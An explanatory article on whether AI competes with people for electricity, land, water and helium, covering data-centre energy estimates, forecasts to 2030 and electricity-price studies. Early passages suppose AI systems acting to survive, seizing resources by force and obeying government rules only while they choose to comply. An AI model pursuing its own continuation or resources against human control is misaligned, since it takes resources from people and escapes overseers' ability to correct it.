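# Competition between AI systems and people for energy and materials, and the effect of cleaner and smaller hardware

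## What it means for AI and people to compete for energy and materials

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on electricity and on chips made using metals, gases and water. The data centres that house the chips take up land, and most draw on the same grid as the homes around them. People need all of these resources too. The amounts AI uses are still small worldwide. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts data centres of every kind, including those unrelated to AI, at about 1.5% of the world's electricity use, but more than 20% of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. These shares alone do not determine whether people go short.

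AI and people can compete for energy and materials in two senses. In the first, AI is a product, and the competition is between people, some of whom own or use it. A company buys power for its servers because customers pay for what the servers do, and a household or a steelworks pays more or waits longer. In the second, AI systems hold or seize resources for their own ends. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) distinguishes the two by motive. A system that serves its user gives that user an advantage over other people who want the same thing, such as a job or a ticket to a popular event, while a system that acts to survive would compete with humans for resources much as a second species would.

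AI systems could outbid people for energy and materials without any hostility. In *AI Is Too Busy To Take Your Job*, Poleg explains this through opportunity cost. When energy can decide the outcome in finance or war, it is too valuable to spend on trivial tasks. He adds that food, land and energy have long gone to the most productive people in the same way, even where a wider distribution might have seemed fairer.

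The idea that AI systems themselves compete with people for resources is still mostly theoretical. The economist Anton Korinek, whose framework appears in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, treats both people and machines as users of scarce resources: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". He considers large technology firms the closest thing to such agents today, but firms have human owners and customers, so their demand is hard to separate from human demand. There are also some experiments. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) reports that AI agents produced and traded resources without any economic instructions, but the experimenters had made the agents' continued operation depend on energy. The result is much better evidence of how agents behave under scarcity than of whether the AI systems companies now sell would want energy for themselves.

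When people outbid other people for energy or materials, a government can change the outcome with tariffs, taxes or rules about who gets a grid connection. If the bidders are AI systems with their own goals, those tools work only as long as the systems comply.

### Three conditions for real competition

Economists call a use of a resource rival when it leaves less of the resource, or a higher price for it, for someone else. Three conditions have to hold together before AI is a rival to people in this sense:

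1. Both sides need the same input.
2. The supply of that input cannot grow in the time that matters.
3. The AI side has the money or the power to take it.

AI systems and people can compete for the same input even when they use it differently. A data centre built on farmland, for example, takes up land that could grow food. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) points to cornfields in Virginia that developers have turned over to servers. It describes data centres as competing with plants for space, water and sunlight, and with animals and people for water and energy.

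*Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides from the Joint Vienna Institute (JVI), separates factors of production that an economy can reproduce, such as computing equipment and robots, from those it cannot, such as land, energy and raw materials. This division is too strict for electricity, because people can build power stations, and the main difficulty is how long that takes. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, says in *Energy demand from AI* that a developer can have a data centre running in two to three years, while the energy system around it takes longer to plan and build. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, from Works in Progress, makes the same point about the United States, which it says has enough electricity but connects new plants and new users to the grid too slowly. The median wait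 for a power plant to be connected rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, observes that energy costs little compared with the hardware it runs. An operator who can afford the chips can probably afford the power, even at a price that households would struggle to pay. AI systems that act for themselves could take resources by force instead of buying them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this as a "jungle economy", in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one holds. In that model, a superior AI ends up with all the resources only if it always wants more. If it wants less than the total, some remains for people.

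A shortage that meets all three conditions can be local and fairly brief. In 2022, parts of the grid in the West London boroughs of Ealing, Hillingdon and Hounslow reached full capacity. The BBC's *New homes may be delayed by power grid capacity* reported a warning from the Greater London Authority, the city's regional government, that housebuilders there might get no electricity until 2030, possibly because of a "rapid influx" of data centres. New housing developments stopped for a time. Then the authority, the grid company and the regulator found short-term fixes, and by early 2025 more than 12,000 homes were connected, according to the London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025).

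The three boroughs had run out of capacity on the local network, although Britain had not run out of electricity. According to a Greater London Authority briefing, connections went to whoever applied first, so the data centres' "power to take it" came from applying earlier rather than paying more. The Authority attributes the constraint largely to data centres, while the London Assembly treats them as one of several sources of growing demand. The acute phase was brief, but the constraint continues until the network is fully upgraded, which the Authority expects by 2037.

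Helium is an example of the other kind of resource, a finite stock that the whole world draws on. Chipmakers use it to hold silicon wafers at a steady temperature during etching, and hospitals use it to cool the magnets in MRI scanners. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, attributes 15% of American helium use to MRI and 17% to a group that includes semiconductors. Nothing can replace helium for cooling below about −256 °C, and large users in the United States seldom recycle it. Helium that escapes drifts into space and is permanently lost.

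Helium is not close to running out, even though losses are permanent. Goodin's figures for identified resources add up to about 40 billion cubic metres, roughly 200 years' supply at the 2025 production rate of about 190 million a year. The 2026 shortage came from the conflict with Iran, which stopped shipments from Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's helium. The Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* describes a bidding war among users that more than doubled prices. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the lost share at about 30% of world supply. AI did not cause any of this, but it did mean that chipmakers and hospitals were competing for the same reduced supply.

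### Power, energy and the inside of a data centre

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A device that draws one kilowatt (kW) for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of energy. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. An American home uses about 10,791 kWh a year, which *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026) converts to a continuous load of about 1.23 kW.

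Fuel use depends on the total energy consumed, while the size of the cables and the number of power stations depend on peak power demand. West London's shortage was of peak power. Comparisons with homes often confuse the two measures. Works in Progress equates the 1.2 GW that the Stargate campus in Texas is expected to draw at its peak with 313,000 homes. That is 3.8 kW per home, which only makes sense at a busy hour. At a home's average load of 1.23 kW, the campus's peak draw equals that of about 975,000 homes.

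A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that process and store data, with its own power supply and cooling. In centres built for AI, most of the computing is done by accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that specialise in the arithmetic AI models need. According to the IEA, servers use about 60% of the electricity in modern data centres on average, storage about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% at the most efficient large sites and more than 30% at less efficient ones that companies run for themselves. Batteries and backup generators provide power during outages and are rarely used.

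Ostrovsky reports that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the AI chips, and that cooling uses a large part of the rest. At a site where cooling takes only 7%, most of the power that doesn't reach the chips must go to other uses, such as the other server components. A computation therefore uses more energy than the chip's own rating suggests.

These machines do two kinds of work. Training builds a model by adjusting it to vast amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10²⁶ calculations and a chatbot's reply at around 10¹⁴, so one training run takes about as much computation as a trillion replies. It is uncertain which use takes more energy overall. Our World in Data thinks inference probably does, and notes that training xAI's large model Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2%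 of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. But that figure covers only the final training run. According to Ostrovsky, companies use many times as much computation on experiments and unreleased models, so training in the wider sense takes much more energy than the final runs alone.

### The energy identity

The energy that AI uses is a product of four terms:

energy = number of tasks × computation per task × energy per computation × overhead for cooling and power delivery

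A task can be a chatbot's reply, a video or a training run. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations. Energy per computation covers all the computing equipment, including memory and networking as well as the accelerator. Overhead is the site's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. Engineers call this ratio power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a value of 1 would mean that no energy was used for cooling or lost in power delivery. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses 1.05 to 1.40 as the likely range, based on public reports from the largest operators.

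An engineer can also calculate the same total from the equipment. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) calculates it from the number of accelerators, their average power draw, the fraction of capacity in use, the hours of operation and the PUE. This method is more convenient for estimating one site's load, while the task-based method is better for explaining why the load changes.

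Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a service handles one billion tasks a day, each task takes 3,000 trillion operations, and the equipment does one trillion operations per joule (a joule is one watt for one second). Each task then needs 3,000 joules, or 3,600 joules (one watt-hour) after multiplying by an overhead of 1.2. A billion tasks a day use one gigawatt-hour, which adds up to 0.365 TWh a year. The average power is about 42 megawatts, about the same as the average demand of 34,000 American homes.

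If engineers double the efficiency of the equipment and the other terms stay the same, the daily total falls to half a gigawatt-hour. If a tenth of the tasks also change into jobs that need 100 times the computation, the average computation per task rises 10.9-fold, and the service uses about 5.5 gigawatt-hours a day, more than five times its original use.

Only the details of that second step are invented. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. The IEA also reports that video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agentic tasks (jobs in which a model takes many steps and calls tools by itself) can use hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply. It attributes AI's energy demand to efficiency, uptake and the shift to heavier uses, which are three of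 the four terms under other names.

The identity is true by definition, so errors come from the values people put into it, and "task" is the least precisely defined term. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy figures for 19 kinds of AI task, finds that published values disagree and that "Most of this spread is not physics." Two estimates for a short chatbot exchange show how this can happen. Google's figure for its Gemini model, which Our World in Data cites, is 0.24 watt-hours for the median text query. Ostrovsky's estimate is about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

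### The claim to be tested

Some argue that technology will end competition between AI and people for energy and materials, because power is getting cleaner, hardware is getting smaller and more efficient, and an AI needs no body. Each of these factors would affect the competition at a different point.

Cleaner power does not change any term of the identity. A task uses the same number of kilowatt-hours whether they come from a wind farm or a coal plant. Cleaner power reduces pollution, which harms people in a different way from competition. It can ease competition only through the conditions, either by making supply grow faster or by giving data centres a source that nobody else would have used. Whether power is clean is also a separate matter from how fast it can be built. Ostrovsky's example of a quick build is a 140-megawatt data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days with natural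 gas turbines.

More efficient hardware lowers the energy per computation. Better cooling lowers the overhead ratio, but the possible gain is modest, because going from 1.40 to 1.05 saves a quarter of the energy and the ratio cannot drop below 1. The number of tasks and the computation per task can still rise, and cheaper computation may itself increase them, which economists call rebound. Smaller hardware can also reduce the silicon and metal needed for each computation, which the identity leaves out, and so ease the demand for shared materials. But small hardware can still draw a lot of power. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about as big as a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households.

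AI without bodies avoids the motors, batteries and metal that robots need, none of which the identity includes. Lacking a body instead affects whether AI and people need the same input. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) takes this furthest, arguing that an AI needs no oxygen, food or sunlight and could live in deserts or deep underground, on resources that people hardly use. This is one author's speculation, and *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives a reason to doubt that it would be enough to avoid competition. The paper argues that with sufficiently advanced technology, the separate limits on different resources would become a single limit on energy, because energy could overcome the others. An AI that had no use for farmland or fresh water would then still need the same energy that people depended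 on for everything else.

Cleaner and smaller hardware does not by itself reduce the AI side's money or influence. Electricity is a small part of an AI operator's budget, so using less energy per task does little to weaken the operator's bid for more electricity.

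## Measurements and forecasts of AI's electricity use

Nobody meters AI's electricity use separately. Meters measure what a whole building draws, and Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that AI usually runs in large data centres that also handle search, social media and online shopping. Every worldwide figure for AI's use is therefore an estimate. Published estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from about 155 to about 1,900 TWh a year, mostly because analysts count different things.

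Koomey and Masanet think many recent assessments of AI's effects lack rigour. They consider AI's direct electricity use the easiest effect to quantify, but even there they find data gaps and inconsistent methods.

### Three ways of counting

To make a bottom-up estimate, an analyst multiplies the number of AI chips that manufacturers have shipped by the power each chip draws, adds the power for cooling and other equipment, and multiplies the total by an assumed number of running hours. The shipment numbers are fairly reliable because the large manufacturers publish accounts. The assumption about running hours is much weaker, because sales records don't show how heavily a chip is used or whether a recently sold chip has yet been installed in a building with power.

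Top-down estimates start from electricity use that utilities have metered or companies have reported. Where they exist, these figures are the best for data centres as a whole. Ireland's statistics office, for example, publishes the metered use of the country's data centres. But metered totals don't show how much electricity went to AI uses such as chatbots and how much to others such as video streaming, and many companies publish nothing, or only one total for all their operations. According to the IEA, open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity use, and there are no comprehensive statistics on how much people use AI.

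Analysts can also estimate the power capacity of individual data centers. Epoch AI does this using satellite images, permits, company statements and sometimes drone or thermal images. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that researchers either infer a site's power from the cooling equipment they can see or, when they know which chips are inside, multiply the number of chips by the power that each chip's server draws. The chip count is more reliable but harder to get. About 80% of the time, the estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts (MW) probably has a capacity between about 710 and 1,400 MW.

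Small sites are hard to find this way, and Epoch mostly leaves out those below about 100 MW. Images of a roof also don't show how heavily the servers inside are used. But coverage is improving quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%.

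For its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA combined data on AI server shipments with satellite images of 93 large "AI factories", according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts the capacity of those sites at 17 GW in September 2026, ten times the figure two years earlier, and at about 50 GW once they are complete.

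### Energy used and power installed

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that all data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year. Use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Our World in Data splits the IEA's total into 155 TWh for AI-focused sites and 330 TWh for the rest. The growth rates imply that AI-focused sites used about 103 TWh in 2024 and that use at other sites grew by only about 6%. AI-focused sites therefore accounted for a third of the electricity used in 2025 and nearly three quarters of the growth.

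The term "AI-focused" describes buildings, and ordinary data centres also run some AI. AI-focused buildings used about 25% of data-centre electricity in 2024. Counting servers instead gives a lower share. Koomey and Masanet cite an IEA estimate that accelerated servers, the kind with AI chips, used about 15% that year.

Even the share of world electricity depends on whether the total is generation or consumption. Our World in Data divides the 485 TWh by the 31,800 TWh that power stations generated and gets 1.5%. Dividing by the 28,600 TWh consumed, a figure from IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) that leaves out losses on the way to customers, gives 1.7%.

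Epoch AI, which measures power instead of energy, estimates that all the AI chips that major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by that type's maximum rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and power distribution. The chips alone therefore account for 12 GW. The factor of 2.5 comes from a data centre with one recent type of Nvidia server, and a factor of 2 would lower the estimate to 24 GW.

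If 30 GW of equipment ran at full power all year, it would use 30 × 8.76 = 263 TWh. That is 70% more than the IEA's figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused sites, but the two estimates are compatible because the 30 GW existed only at the end of the year and equipment rarely runs at its rated maximum. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. If AI capacity rose smoothly from 15 GW to 30 GW during 2025, it averaged about 21.6 GW, which would use 190 TWh over the year at full power. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the sites it tracks at 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Applying that range to the 190 TWh gives 114 to 152 TWh, close to the IEA's figure. Some of this agreement is luck, since one estimate covers chips and the other covers buildings.

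The gap between capacity and actual use is wider for data centres as a whole. TRT Haber puts the world's current data centre capacity at 120 GW, which would use 1,051 TWh a year if it ran constantly. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, or 46% of that. The real fraction is a little higher, because the capacity figure is from 2026. Converting gigawatts to terawatt-hours as if data centres always ran at full capacity therefore overstates energy use by about 50% for AI and by a factor of about two for data centres in general.

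Capacity is still the better guide to whether a new factory or housing estate can connect to the grid, as in West London.

The data company S&P Global puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 788 TWh, which is higher than the IEA's figure. Assumptions about running hours probably explain part of this gap too. According to Our World in Data, S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how much of it is in use. S&P also includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh, which would explain up to two thirds of the gap. Neither organisation publishes enough about its method to explain the rest.

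### The estimate of 1.1% of world energy

The highest recent estimate comes from *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* (Kolasi and Damiani, 2026), which puts AI's use at almost 1,900 TWh in 2026, or about 1.1% of the world's energy use. Our World in Data's figure is 0.1–0.2%. Kolasi and Damiani describe their estimate as a first approximation and show each step, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

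Kolasi and Damiani start from S&P's figure of 788 TWh instead of the IEA's 485 TWh because S&P's covers more kinds of facility and crypto miners are moving into AI. They then assume that AI uses 40% of that total, or 315 TWh, though they admit that nobody can prove this share. The IEA's split implies 32%. They argue that the usual methods miss the ordinary processors that prepare training data and the network equipment that links the chips, which is a reasonable objection to counting only accelerated servers.

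Next they convert electricity into primary energy, which is the energy in the fuel before a power station burns it. They assume that fossil-fuel plants turn 36% of that energy into electricity and nuclear plants 33%, and they leave renewable electricity unconverted. This raises 315 TWh to 709 TWh. The conversion is correct for calculating a share of the world's primary energy. Applying it to the IEA's 155 TWh gives about 350 TWh, or 0.2% of the world total. The rest of their total comes from outside data centres.

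| Item in Kolasi and Damiani's total for 2026 | TWh |
|---|---|
| AI's electricity in data centres, as primary energy | 709 |
| Extra energy use that AI causes elsewhere (rebound) | 568 |
| Industrial robots | 248 |
| Making chips | 120 |
| Freight | 80 |
| Making solar panels, wind turbines and batteries | 70 |
| Metals other than steel | 37 |
| Steel | 34 |
| Construction work | 20 |
| Data networks | 3 |
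| **Total** | **1,889** |

Kolasi and Damiani class every industrial robot as "physical AI", so they count the full electricity use of all five million, including machines that repeat the same weld all day. Their figure for each robot's electricity use comes from the previous decade.

The rebound estimate is weaker still. Kolasi and Damiani assume that each unit of energy AI uses would save ten units elsewhere over five years, and that people would respond by using 140% of the energy saved (the rebound). This gives 7,100 TWh of savings and a net increase in energy use of 2,840 TWh, or 568 TWh a year. None of these figures was measured. With a rebound of 80%, the same formula gives a net saving of about 284 TWh a year, so whether AI raises or lowers energy use in this estimate depends on the assumed rebound.

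Without the robots and the rebound, the total is about 1,070 TWh, or 0.6% of world energy. About a third of that is the energy for making and moving equipment, which the IEA's 485 TWh leaves out. Kolasi and Damiani are right that this energy use is real and that some of it competes with other uses. They report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, uses roughly 10% of Taiwan's electricity. But some of their supply-chain figures are little more than placeholders. For example, they assign data centres 1% of the world's freight because data centres use about 1% of the world's primary energy.

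The IEA's narrower boundary is more useful for assessing competition over electricity, because a household near a data centre competes with it for power from the same grid, not for the heat lost at a gas plant or the diesel used to transport the servers.

### What the forecasts for 2030 assume

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, with use growing about 14% a year from 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA forecasts total electricity use of 33,600 TWh that year, so data centres would use a little under 3%. They would account for less than a tenth of the growth in demand. Factories, air conditioning and electric vehicles are among the larger causes of the rest.

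The 14% is an average of two different trends. *Powering the Digital Economy* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, shows electricity use tripling at AI-optimised data centres by 2030 and rising 40% at conventional ones. Tripling in five years is about 25% a year, half the growth rate of 2025. If electricity use at AI-optimised centres kept growing at 50% a year instead, they would use nearly 1,200 TWh in 2030, and all data centres together about 1,650 TWh.

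The IEA expects slower growth because it thinks the industry cannot get equipment and grid connections fast enough. The forecast growth also depends on people taking up new and heavier uses, such as AI agents, because chatbots alone could hardly use the capacity of the new data centres. According to Kauf's slides, if data centres put all their present electricity into simple text generation, they could produce more text than every adult in the world could read in a year.

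The IEA's April forecast of 465 TWh for AI-focused sites in 2030 may well be too low. Epoch's database listed 99 sites with 20.4 GW in late November 2026, counting cooling and other overhead. If those sites hold about 44% of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch's sites did in September, the world total is about 46 GW. At 70% average use, that would be some 280 TWh a year, and one more year of doubling would take it past the IEA's forecast. This calculation is rough because the 44% is a share of computing capacity, not power. But the forecast can now be right only if growth slows sharply and soon. Our World in Data notes that some critics consider the IEA among the most conservative forecasters of AI demand. The agency has since raised its figure slightly, and Asianet Newsable reports 1,000 TWh for 2030 in the *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

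Forecasts based on chip production are much higher. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites research by the think tank RAND in which AI data centres need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. The same report gives a forecast of about 21 GW for 2025, so reaching the upper figure would require growth of 73% a year for five years. At 70% average use, 327 GW of capacity would consume about 2,000 TWh a year, more than four times the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites. RAND's method extends the exponential growth of chip supply without accounting for whether the power stations can be built, which is the constraint the IEA's forecast depends on.

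The most cited forecast for the United States is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. Its 2024 report estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use between 325 and 580 TWh by 2028, or 6.7% to 12%. That is growth of 13% to 27% a year. The laboratory counted servers using shipment data, and its range for 2028 reflects different assumptions about how many AI servers companies will buy, how heavily they will use them and how they will cool them. The upper end of the range is nearly 80% above the lower end, even though the researchers had good data and were forecasting only a few years ahead.

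Some forecasts of AI's power demand in the United States have risen quickly. In August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, and Epoch put AI's power capacity in the country at about 5 GW and expected more than 50 GW by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky wrote that demand could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued. The 5 GW estimate was probably too low, since Epoch later estimated 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 and a large share of AI computing is in the United States.

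Ostrovsky compares the 100 GW with the 120 GW that American industry used on average in 2025. But if the 100 GW is capacity, average use would be 60 to 80 GW, which would still be at least half of industry's average.

Small differences in growth rates matter even more for the largest training runs. S&P Global reports EPRI's estimate that the power needed for a single run will grow two- to threefold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW in 2028 and 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The upper figure is twice the lower one in 2028 and four times it in 2030.

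#### The largest single site

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In early November 2026 the largest site was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, with 1,037 MW for computing hardware. Later that month Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 MW.

If the record kept doubling every ten months from there, it would be above 4 GW by spring 2028. The largest project that Epoch tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, has a planned capacity of 2.3 GW. Epoch counts only projects where construction has started, and developers can now go from empty land to a working site in under two years, so a larger site could still be built in time if work on it began almost immediately.

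The trend also describes only one site at a time. If companies concentrate their chips in fewer places, the record can double while total use grows more slowly. The trend does not measure computing capacity, which grows faster than power use as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months. For people nearby, though, the size of the largest site may matter more than any world total. Kauf's slides list 21 large AI data centres that developers are building in the United States, and all but two are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

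### Duplicate requests and supply bottlenecks

American utilities produce their own forecasts to decide what to build. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds these forecasts together, found that in 2022 utilities expected peak demand to grow by 24 GW over the next five years, and that by 2025 they expected five-year growth of 166 GW. These figures cover all customers, including new factories. They are also partly based on developers' requests for power, and because a request costs much less than a data centre, some of the requested projects may never be built.

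Suppose a company wants to build one 1 GW data centre. It doesn't know where it can get power soonest, so it applies to three utilities and plans to accept the first good offer. If each utility includes the request in its forecast, the national total contains 3 GW for a project that will use 1 GW at most. A utility can discount requests that look speculative, but it often can't see what the company has told neighbouring utilities. Developers competing for the same customer can inflate the total in the same way.

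Even real data centre projects often start with larger grid connections than they need, the IEA notes, and fill up with servers gradually. This leaves the grid operator unsure how much power each site will draw at the peak.

Some proposals add up to more data-centre capacity than can be built. *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. According to Asianet Newsable, the IEA finds that planned capacity in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas far exceeds the peak demand their grids can support, and says that developers will not build all of it. TRT Haber reports that in August 2026 developers in the United States had plans for about 180 GW of new gas-fired plants linked to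 data centres, while the IEA expects the whole world to add only about 120 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030.

Supply bottlenecks limit how many genuine projects can go ahead on time. Kauf's slides list gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, computer memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. A data centre needs all of them, so its opening date depends on whichever takes longest. In April the IEA expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. The agency says these bottlenecks have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

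A bottleneck delays demand without removing it, so electricity use could rise faster after 2030 if manufacturers expand and the waiting projects still make commercial sense. The IEA also considers this possible. Financing could also limit demand. The IEA points out that data centres now depend on outside investors, so a loss of confidence in AI would cut electricity demand regardless of the supply chain.

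Errors in forecasting data centres' electricity demand can leave other customers worse off, even when the data centres use no extra electricity. A utility may build power lines for data centres that never open if it plans for every connection request, or run out of capacity for homes and factories that apply later if it dismisses too many.

### Earlier forecasts that failed

In 1999 Mark Mills and Peter Huber wrote in *Forbes* that computers and the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and could take half of the grid's output within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Jonathan Koomey, found that their calculation overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. Mills and Huber had assumed, for instance, that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed 1,000 watts, when most needed a small fraction of that. Projecting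 rapid growth from this inflated estimate made the error in their forecast far larger.

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a different mistake in 2015. Their worst-case scenario assumed that data traffic would keep growing very fast while the energy used per unit of data fell slowly. On those assumptions, communication technology, including data centres, networks and people's own devices, would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. Traffic did grow, but efficiency improved much faster than they had assumed. Koomey and Masanet put all computing equipment, including cryptocurrency mining, at about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, so Andrae and Edler's central scenario of about 21% also looks far too high.

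Efficiency is the easiest term to get wrong over long periods, because an error in its yearly rate of change compounds. Suppose traffic grows tenfold in ten years. Total energy use rises to six times its original level if energy per unit of traffic falls by 5% a year, but hardly changes if it falls by 20% a year.

Forecasters can also underestimate growth. Koomey and Masanet describe how data centres' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, then grew more slowly, and hardly grew from 2010 to 2018. A forecaster who expected it to stay flat would have missed the later increase. The IEA's estimates, in Our World in Data's chart, rise from about 270 TWh in 2020 to 485 TWh in 2025.

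Koomey and Masanet recommend that forecasters publish several scenarios instead of one number, and vary five things: demand for AI services, the efficiency of computing, cooling and power delivery, physical constraints on construction, and government policy. The IEA already does some of this. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports that, in the agency's 2025 study, data centre demand could differ from the main forecast by up to 45% and could reach about 4.4% of world electricity by 2035.

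Today's forecasters have an advantage over Mills and Huber and over Andrae and Edler because much of the equipment that will draw power before 2030 is already on order or under construction. They can count chips and buildings and compare the results. For later years they have no building sites to count, so their estimates depend almost entirely on how much AI they think people will want and how efficiently they think computers will supply it.

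## Price studies: what data centres do to other people's electricity bills

Economists disagree about whether data centres raise or lower other people's electricity bills. One team finds that data centres lowered American household prices over the past decade, while others find that they raised wholesale prices, the prices factories pay or the cost of the grid. Most of these results can be true together because they cover different prices, places and years.

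### How a new customer changes everyone else's bill

Grid operators run the cheapest power plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. In a wholesale market, every plant running in a given hour usually receives the price of the most expensive one needed, so a large new customer raises the price of energy for everybody. If the plants or power lines are already at capacity, someone also has to build more.

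A large part of each electricity bill pays for things that cost the same however much electricity people use, such as wires, substations and the loans on power stations. Utilities spread these fixed costs over their sales, so a new customer that buys a lot of electricity leaves less for everyone else to pay.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility sells 10 TWh a year, has fixed costs of $900 million and buys energy at $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Its average price is $90 + $40 = $130 per MWh, or 13 cents per kWh. A data centre then adds 1 TWh of demand. If the system has spare capacity, the energy price might rise to $42 while fixed costs per MWh fall to $82, and the average price drops 5% to $124. If the utility must instead spend another $200 million a year on lines and plants, and the energy price rises to $46, the average price goes up 12% to $146.

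Making the data centre pay the extra $200 million would help the other customers but not fully protect them. If the data centre paid that and nothing towards the old fixed costs, the other customers would still pay $90 + $46 = $136, because the energy price rose for everyone.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, derive a general condition from this: new demand lowers the average price if supplying one more unit of electricity, including the cost of keeping enough plants to meet peak demand, costs less than the average price customers now pay per unit. They think this was true almost everywhere in the United States during their study period, which ended in 2024. The condition assumes that companies can build new capacity freely.

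### Wholesale prices

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas and the University of California, Davis, estimates how data centres affect wholesale electricity prices. The economists simulate the cheapest way for power plants to meet demand each hour, with 23 regional markets trading over lines of limited capacity, and compare prices with and without data centres. In the October 2026 revision, they estimate that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025. The national increase reaches 12.3% by 2028 in their preferred scenario. Trade between regions spreads the increase to places with few data centres.

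These results replace widely quoted figures from March 2026. Kay and colleagues then estimated the effect so far at 2–6%, and projected that the rise by 2028 could be 20% with a moderate build-out or 50% with an extreme one. That version did not account for how trade between regions would respond to the new demand. Including this response raised the estimate for the past and lowered the forecast, which is a reason to be cautious about both.

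The least certain input is how much power data centres draw. About a third of the sites in the March version's database had no reported capacity, so the economists estimated it from each site's age and characteristics. They also had to assume how heavily the sites were used. For past years, they removed the data centres from the simulation but left the power stations as they were. This isolates the short-run effect on prices, but it doesn't account for any power stations built to serve the data centres.

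About half of the extra money that generators receive is a transfer from customers. Wind farms and old nuclear plants earn more when a gas plant sets a higher price, even though their own costs haven't changed. So customers pay for the extra fuel that data centres require and also pay more for electricity that the grid would have produced anyway.

Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices because energy makes up only roughly half of a typical retail price, according to the Dallas researchers' estimate reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *One monthly bill Americans can’t avoid is quietly surging*. A 6.9% wholesale rise would therefore add about 3.5% to a bill if nothing else changed. The article also notes that increases take time to reach bills. In *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) expect data centres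 to add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to overall American consumer price inflation in 2030.

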